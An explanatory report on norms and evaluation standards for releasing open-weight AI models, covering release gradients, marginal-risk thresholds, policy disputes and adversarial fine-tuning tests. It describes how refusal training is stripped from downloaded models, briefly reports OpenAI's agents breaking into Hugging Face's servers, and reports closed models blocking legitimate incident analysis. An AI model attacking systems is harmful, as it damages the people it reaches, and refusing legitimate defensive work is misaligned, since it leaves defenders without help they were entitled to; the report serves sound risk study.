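# Norms and evaluation standards for releasing open-weight AI models

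## What an open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters the public can download. People run these models on their own hardware, adapt them and share them, often without any contact with the developer. Closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the provider's servers, and users reach them through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, at more than 200,000. The dispute over release norms concerns the small share of these at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Some of their skills could help a person break into computer systems or work towards a biological weapon,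 and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

### What a download contains

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it computes with. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights set how strongly each part of the input counts at each step, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the predictions more accurate. The weights store nearly everything the model has learned. The architecture (the layout of the layers) and the inference code (the program that runs the model) are small and easy to reproduce by comparison.

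Even a very large model is easy to copy. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder because the machine has to hold the weights in fast memory, which at this size requires a cluster of specialised processors, owned or rented. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The hardware barrier is much lower for smaller models.

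Someone who holds the weights can run the model offline, which keeps private data on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose), publish a changed copy, called a derivative, and examine the model's internal computation, which some safety research requires. An API user sends requests and receives answers. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run the training on their own machines and can refuse a job. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists five properties that set open weights apart, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. Users get broader access, more room to customise, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally, while developers can no longer withdraw access or monitor or moderate use.

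This freedom can be useful, as it was after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. Safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the reverse engineering by Hugging Face's investigators as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

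### Open-weight and open-source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Because full modification takes more than the weights, the developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a complete description of it is enough. Developers and journalists often use "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model.

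A finer scale comes from White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*. They separate completeness (how many of the materials behind a model are out) from openness (whether the licences permit free use), and sort 17 components into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
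- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, with the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

A restrictive licence on any required component disqualifies the release from the class. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, came with its data and code, but White and colleagues do not classify it as open because its licence forbids certain uses. A Class III release does not have to include training code, so it can count as an open model under their scheme and still fail the Open Source AI Definition.

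These distinctions matter less for risk than for science. Training data and code let outsiders check a developer's claims and reproduce its work, but a person can misuse a model with the weights alone. A licence does not stop them either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. The narrower term "open-weight" is therefore useful because it names the component that determines what outsiders can do with a model.

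### The range of access

Publishing the weights is one of several release options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks them from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a version with seven levels. The table follows the report's version, with one example, GPT-J, taken from Solaiman.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
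|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model for itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the provider | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
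| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Zhang draws a line between the fourth and fifth rows. Through the fourth row, the developer can still update filters, revoke access or shut the system down, but from the fifth row on, none of those remedies reaches the copies that people have downloaded. Solaiman's gradient also includes staged release, which is better understood as a move through several rows than as a row of its own. A developer might begin with vetted testers, move to a public API and publish the weights last, learning something at each step while it can still stop.

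*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping other models closed might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power.

### What the developer gives up

A provider that runs a closed model sees users' requests, so it can look for patterns of abuse, ask customers who they are and close their accounts. According to CBS News, when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen their requests or cut off their access. Many developers of open-weight models also sell access through an API, where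 they can monitor use and close accounts, but a user who expects to be banned has good reason to download the model instead.

Users can also choose not to run external filters, which are separate programs that screen a request before the model receives it or an answer before the user does. A filter is still worth publishing alongside the weights, since it guards against accidents and saves work for companies that build honest products. Labels on generated content have the same weakness. A provider can watermark everything its servers produce, but someone running the weights at home can skip that step.

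Faults in an open-weight model are also harder to patch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. A few months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face at the time of the comparison. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not force them to, and products built on the old weights would keep the fault until their owners switched.

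A released model cannot be recalled because every downloaded copy is complete, runs without contacting a server, and never expires. Taking the files down still has some use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal by a hosting platform a significant barrier to casual malicious users, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both measures slow the spread, but they don't stop a determined person who already has the file or knows someone who does.

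A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, as Tse and colleagues point out, but it cannot close a model it has already opened. Waiting has disadvantages, especially for researchers and small companies, but a later release can end them. After a mistaken release, the developer can only try to limit the damage.

### Why refusal training does not hold

A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is one safeguard that is released with the weights. After the main phase of training, developers train the model further on examples of good behaviour, including examples in which it declines such requests. Because this training changes the parameters themselves, the user cannot simply leave it out as they would a filter.

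People who download an open-weight model can train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first, long phase of training, and refusal training mainly changes when the model will use that knowledge, without removing it. Further training can reverse this change with far less effort than it took to build the model, and the UK AI Security Institute describes the removal of safeguards from open-weight models as quick and cheap. Users sometimes weaken refusals by accident, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect.

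Misusers don't need the skill to remove a model's refusals themselves, because once one person has shared a version without them, others can download it. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common name for models stripped of their refusals. Some will be duplicates or toys, so the figure is a poor measure of danger, but it does show that people already share these modified models widely. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. Refusals in an open-weight model are therefore a default that users can remove, though they remain useful for those who keep them.

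### Three precedents

Developers' habits in this area come largely from a few releases, each of which changed what people expected of the next.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals left time to analyse risks and benefits before the next release. Each release was irreversible, but the earlier ones were of weaker models.

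During the delay, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text generated by GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing.

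Other laboratories adopted staged release, among them Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington. Yet by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The episode made staged release a respectable practice, but it gains time only if nobody else publishes first. Large companies drew a more cautious or more commercial lesson, and in Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022, the more powerful language models after GPT-2 tended to be closed.

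Solaiman judged gated downloads, in which a developer gives the weights only to approved applicants, unreliable as a technical control because researchers share files with one another. In a related case, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access. A larger leak followed within weeks of Solaiman's assessment. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted them as a torrent, a file that users copy directly from one another, and the approval process no longer controlled who had the model. After that, developers could hardly count on a gated download to restrict access. That July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download and most commercial uses.

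DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed expectations of what open-weight models could do and who would make them. R1 performed comparably to o1, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on a number of benchmarks, and its release sent American AI stocks down. Chinese firms followed with dozens of other open releases, according to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*. When DeepSeek previewed V4 fifteen months later, an analyst quoted in *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) called it a follow-through on the same trend. By then, people expected several companies to release weights close to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind it. This complicates the decision for a developer considering restraint, because someone else may soon publish what it holds back.

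### Who releases weights now

DeepSeek remains among the most prominent developers of open-weight models. In October 2026 it followed V4 with an updated smaller model, V4.1 Flash 1017, which comes first in Brand and Lambert's (2026) survey of releases, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. Its Chinese rival Moonshot AI has moved from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 since April. Moonshot says K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in certain categories. Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Z.AI and the electronics maker Xiaomi also publish weights. Outside China, the main developers releasing weights are Mistral in France and Meta, Thinking Machines and OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

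These companies have no common rule on when to publish. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could, after minimal evaluation, freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Some developers have begun to set their own conditions. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk-management framework that restricts the release of future models' weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

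## Choosing a release threshold and a baseline

A developer that sets conditions on its own releases, as DeepSeek has now done, has to choose a release threshold, which is the level of capability or risk at which it will add safeguards or delay or withhold the weights. It also has to choose a baseline, meaning the existing models, tools or human performance it compares the new model with. A model can seem far more dangerous when compared with a search engine than with the best model already available for download, so a developer that picks the baseline after seeing the test results can justify almost any decision.

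### Four views of the threshold

Many companies that build on open weights want developers to be free to publish unless someone can show marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The best argument for this view is that a frightening answer from a model proves little by itself. Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) points out that the same information is on the internet. Two studies cited in the paper found that language models did not significantly improve access to this information. Withholding a model because of such answers would deprive researchers and small firms of a useful tool without hindering attackers.

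Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. They would release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that someone can manage its risks, and they warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. The strictest version of this view sets an absolute limit, such as a level of skill in virology above which the weights stay private regardless of what other models are available. Tse and colleagues would suspend any release that crosses a red line, and DeepSeek's framework distinguishes three levels. Everyone can know an absolute limit in advance, and a rival's careless release does not change it. Its weakness is that a high test score may not lead to real harm, since someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

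A third possibility is to let the threshold depend on how well society can defend itself. A model that helps design dangerous DNA is less of a threat if DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) proposes that experts in exposed fields, such as energy and biosecurity, lead the work of preparing society's defences. It also proposes tiers in which more capable models face stricter conditions before release. This approach reflects the fact that harm depends on the victim's defences as well as the attacker's tools, but a developer can neither control those defences nor easily measure them.

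Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would test all sufficiently capable models for dangerous skills, open and closed alike, and use the results to judge whether open ones are riskier. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also wants rules to depend on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone. The appeal of this approach is that it treats models consistently, so a closed model that anyone can trick into helping with an attack is not exempt just because its weights are private. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also opposes a prohibition but expects open-weight models to need different rules, because users can change them and developers cannot recall them.

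### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, a computer security practice. They showed what each step requires by applying it to non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images made of people without their consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Here, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
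2. **Establish the existing risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns between them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Open image models made matters worse because someone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no technical skill. There were already real victims.
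5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Platforms can still act against models tailored to this use and against the images themselves.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools for this, no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both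 assumptions date from early 2024, so a developer releasing a model now would have to repeat the analysis rather than cite it.

The fourth step does not specify a baseline. An assessor can compare a release with the world as it is, or with a hypothetical alternative such as offering the same model only through an API. The API comparison requires a realistic estimate of how well the API's safeguards work, since users get around those too.

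When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increased risk. People who want to release a model unless someone proves marginal risk will treat such a gap in the evidence as permission, while people who want proof of safety will treat it as a reason to wait. The method cannot settle this disagreement, and Kapoor and colleagues do not offer it as a complete rule for releases. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

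### The NTIA's advice and what followed

The US government took up the same idea in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had asked the Commerce Department for advice on models with public weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments before answering. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

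- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models already public.

The agency added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. This seems to conflict with the third condition, under which a model no worse than those already public adds no marginal risk. The two are consistent if they apply to different decisions. The NTIA used marginal risk to decide what the government should restrict, and banning one more equivalent model would achieve little. A developer deciding whether to publish can hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires.

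The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but people were making abusive sexual images with much smaller models. The definition therefore excluded the models used for the very misuse where Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk. The NTIA acknowledged that size is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, which is a good reason to base thresholds on tested abilities.

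The NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. For each risk, officials would track warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a skill's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. Restrictions work best during this period.

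The best argument for this advice was that a ban would have cut off the research needed to judge whether a ban was justified. The main argument against it appears in the report itself. Without better monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models were public, so monitoring first is safe only if it produces that evidence before the models are released.

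President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework for developing or deploying open-weight models, and signs of growing official support for American leadership in them. Restrictions were under discussion again in July 2026, when parts of the Trump administration were weighing limits on Chinese models, according to reports cited by PPC Land. By then, the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to a UK AI Security Institute estimate cited by Hedlin. A government that first saw a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model would have about that long to test it, decide and act before open-weight models caught up.

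### When every release looks small

When developers compare each model only with those already public, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test of dangerous skill runs from 0 to 100, real danger begins at 65, and the best open model scores 40. Each new release scores 3 points higher than the last, and its developer publishes it because the difference is small. The ninth release would score 67, above the point where real danger begins.

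| Release (invented figures) | Score | Gain over the best open model | Gain over the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 4th | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 8th | 64 | 3 | 24 |
| 9th | 67 | 3 | 27 |

After *n* releases the best score is 40 + 3*n*, which passes 65 with the ninth release. All nine developers followed the same reasonable rule, and the ninth safety report would show the same 3-point increase as the first.

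Özcan and colleagues made this objection to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, calling the company's comparison with existing models "a moving target". OpenAI had judged gpt-oss not substantially more dangerous than those models. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the example confuses points with harm. If danger begins at 65, the step from 64 to 67 adds a great deal of risk, and a competent assessment would show that. They are right, and this is a good reason to describe marginal risk in terms of what an attacker could do that they couldn't before. But the assessor has to know where the danger begins, and a developer who knows that already has an absolute threshold. A test accurate only to within 3 points cannot reliably tell the eighth model from the ninth. Danger may also rise gradually,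 in which case no single step adds much but the total becomes large.

Another reply is that the ninth developer is responsible only for the last 3 points, because it did not publish the first eight models and could prevent only those points by withholding its own. This is convincing when a developer's model merely equals one that people can already download, but less so when the model sets a new record, because it then becomes the baseline for everyone else.

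Defences may also improve. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that better security raises the danger line by 1 point with every release. The line is then at 65 + *n*, and the models do not cross it until the thirteenth release, which scores 79 against a line of 78. If defences gained 3 points each time, the models would never cross it. So this reply could be right, but someone has to check that defences are keeping pace.

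A developer could also freeze the baseline by comparing every model with the best one available on a fixed date and capping the total gain. With a cap of 20 points above the original 40, the sixth release (58) would pass and the seventh (61) would not. But if a rival releases a model above the cap, the developer would still have to withhold models that add nothing to what the public already has, and so would have a strong reason to abandon the frozen baseline.

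The best fix is to judge models below an absolute limit by a marginal comparison with existing models, and to apply the limit itself to any model that reaches it, even if that model is only a small step beyond earlier ones. Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this. They keep the comparison with existing models, add red lines, and ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress has changed the appropriate threshold.

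Their framework only partly avoids this problem. It bases scrutiny on how far a model is from the frontier set by the best closed models, so a release well below that frontier needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation. If closed models in the invented example had reached 90, an open model at 67 would qualify for the lighter treatment even though it had passed the danger line. Developers who follow the framework therefore need to test for the red lines even when a model is far from the frontier.

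### The four dimensions of the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues set the threshold by considering four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** covers where a model runs and under what constraints, including the law, the users and any oversight. The provider of a closed model can enforce the same conditions on all its customers. Downloaded weights may run in a hospital, a bank or someone's unregulated personal project.
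- **Threat source** covers whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including accidents and faults in the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer. These groups cannot be assessed separately, since ordinary users can download what a professional team has modified.
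- **Enabling capability** covers what the model can do without additional safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, without which a harmful project would fail. Evaluators should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** covers how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it, for instance through better computer security or checks on DNA orders.

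The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than that. A model that was too dangerous to release last year could therefore be acceptable this year if defences have improved enough, or the reverse if they have weakened.

Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement across the four dimensions, without a pass mark for each. This is a reasonable approach because nobody can measure resilience on the same scale as a model's skill at hacking. However, two careful developers could apply the framework to the same model and disagree, and a developer eager to publish could convince itself of an optimistic view of society's defences.

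Tse and colleagues judge a release against the resilience of the society that receives it, but people in any country can download the weights. If only wealthy countries screen DNA orders, an attacker can order from a country that doesn't. For harms that cross borders, such as a pandemic, a cautious developer should set its threshold by the weakest relevant defences it expects to find. It should also allow for those defences getting worse, because the weights will stay in circulation even if a government later cuts its security budget.

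### Does an open model need a lower threshold?

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the same skill is more likely to do harm when anyone can modify the model and nobody monitors its use.

The size of the difference depends on how well the closed model's protections work. On the invented scale, if a provider's filters, monitoring and account bans keep an attacker 10 points below the model's unprotected score, the closed model can score 75 before the attacker reaches the danger line at 65. With an open model, the attacker reaches that line when the model scores 65. If attackers find jailbreaks that cut the protections' effect to 2 points, the closed model's threshold falls to 67 and most of the difference disappears. Tse and colleagues concede that customers have misused closed systems and that paid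 fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's safeguards. A developer or regulator should therefore measure how well a closed provider's protections work before giving its model a higher threshold.

Evaluators also need to avoid counting the effect of fine-tuning twice. Tse and colleagues ask for both a test of what an attacker could extract through fine-tuning and a lower threshold for the model as released. Suppose a model scores 58 as released and 66 after evaluators have trained it as an attacker would. Comparing the 66 with a threshold of 65 already accounts for fine-tuning. If the evaluators also lowered the threshold to 57 to allow for fine-tuning, they would count the same 8 points twice.

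Even the most thorough testing doesn't remove the case for a lower threshold for open-weight models. If evaluators underestimate the risk of a closed model, its provider can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, but the developer of an open model can't recall the released weights. Attackers may also find better ways to use those weights years after the tests. Both points justify requiring a safety margin between the assessed risk and the red line, with a wider margin for open weights.

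Other considerations reduce the difference. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which keeps many would-be attackers from running them. Defenders can also study and build on open weights, and Tse and colleagues accept that this could allow thresholds to rise over time. The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic and defenders gain little from access. A lower threshold is a sensible default in those areas, but developers need more than this argument to decide how much lower to set it.

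### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's response

The argument became a public dispute after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The release prompted the technology industry to organise in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and the letter had 77 signatories by 27 July. By 3 August it had more than 270, according to a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

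The signatories, many of whom profit from open models, argue that open weights let organisations keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and use advanced AI without paying frontier-model prices for every task. They accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not think this justifies a prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

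Amodei replied on 27 July on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He proposed instead to stop sales of advanced chips to China, act against the industrial-scale copying of closed models' abilities by training on their outputs, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models.

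The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Both oppose a ban and want targeted remedies for the unlawful copying of closed models. Amodei objected to the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had been more cautious than his objections imply, at least about safety in general. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety.

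They differ more clearly over timing. A policymaker who waits for demonstrated harm may learn of a danger after the weights are public, whereas Amodei wants developers to test for it before release. The signatories support evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but their letter does not propose making such tests compulsory.

A test that treats open and closed models alike still needs a pass mark, and Amodei does not name one. Regulators also have to decide what to test. If they test each model with its developer's protections, a closed model gets credit for filters and monitoring, while an open model should get little credit for filters that users can remove. If they test the bare weights, closed providers can object that their customers never have access to them. A neutrally worded rule could therefore stop many more open releases than closed ones. This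 may be the right result, but even if regulators test every model, they still have to decide whether open and closed models should face different thresholds.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the technology investor David Sacks objected to a regulatory agency for AI, comparing it to a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, which would not accept the same limits. Amodei had already conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, but he thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

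### What the Hugging Face attack adds

Hugging Face's response to the attack on its servers in July 2026 supports the signatories' claim about defenders. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff had to give an AI model large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable blocked these requests, according to Fortune (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact.

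Keeping a model closed did not prevent the attack, and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the response. A closed provider could solve part of this problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But Hugging Face would still have had to send the attackers' data, and the credentials it contained, to another company. It avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

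The case is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it does not show that they help defenders more than attackers. It is also a single incident in computer security, where a team can fix a vulnerability within days of finding it. Amodei gives biology as an example of a field that may strongly favour attackers. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a benefit to defenders that justifies publishing a model with strong hacking skills would not justify publishing one with equally strong virology skills, so a developer would need a separate threshold for each.

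## Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models have to estimate what an attacker could do with the weights, whatever release threshold they choose. They have often relied on refusal rates, which measure how often a model declines unsafe requests. Because users can train those refusals away, the rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning, and the more general name is adversarial fine-tuning. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight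 model whose developer had reported such a test before release, so the gpt-oss study is the main precedent for anyone planning one.

### Why the released model gives only a lower bound

A test score shows only that a model can do at least that well. A model that scores poorly may lack the ability, but it may also have refused to answer, needed a tool that the evaluators didn't supply, or needed a better prompt. Elicitation means ruling out every explanation except a lack of ability.

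Testing only the released version of a model can greatly underestimate what it can do after fine-tuning. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After adversarial fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts.

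Fine-tuning raises the estimate but does not guarantee that it is the maximum. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract from the weights. That bound holds only for attackers who are no better at tampering than the evaluators. A more skilled team, or an ordinary one using better methods two years later, might extract more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try to teach the model new knowledge by continuing its pre-training, the long first phase of training.

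Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, who made this point more bluntly. He told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer can still reach a useful conclusion about a particular kind of attacker if it specifies which kind.

### Specifying the adversary

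Most developers are vague about which attackers they have in mind. In April 2026 Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve AI companies' safety policies on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker. The start-up Magic is unusually specific about one cyber scenario, in which a talented computer science undergraduate has three months and $1 million worth of computing. Most of the twelve companies make closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little on the subject, although they can do the least to stop an attacker after release.

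Zhang proposes that evaluators describe an attacker by six attributes before running any tests. Each attribute has four or five levels, and the table gives the two ends of each scale.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing app | Extends the limits of what anyone can do with AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant to the harm | Has mastered the field and can innovate in it |
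| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four, sharing every task | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Consumer devices and public resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

The attributes are separate because real attackers can be strong in one and weak in another. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who acts alone over several months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure, up to $1 million and a plan to finish within a week. The student already knows the biology, so an evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning and logistics, using participants with real expertise.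 The criminals know little about their target, so a better test would measure how much faster they can research it with the model. An evaluator who rated both attackers "moderately capable" would probably use the same test for both.

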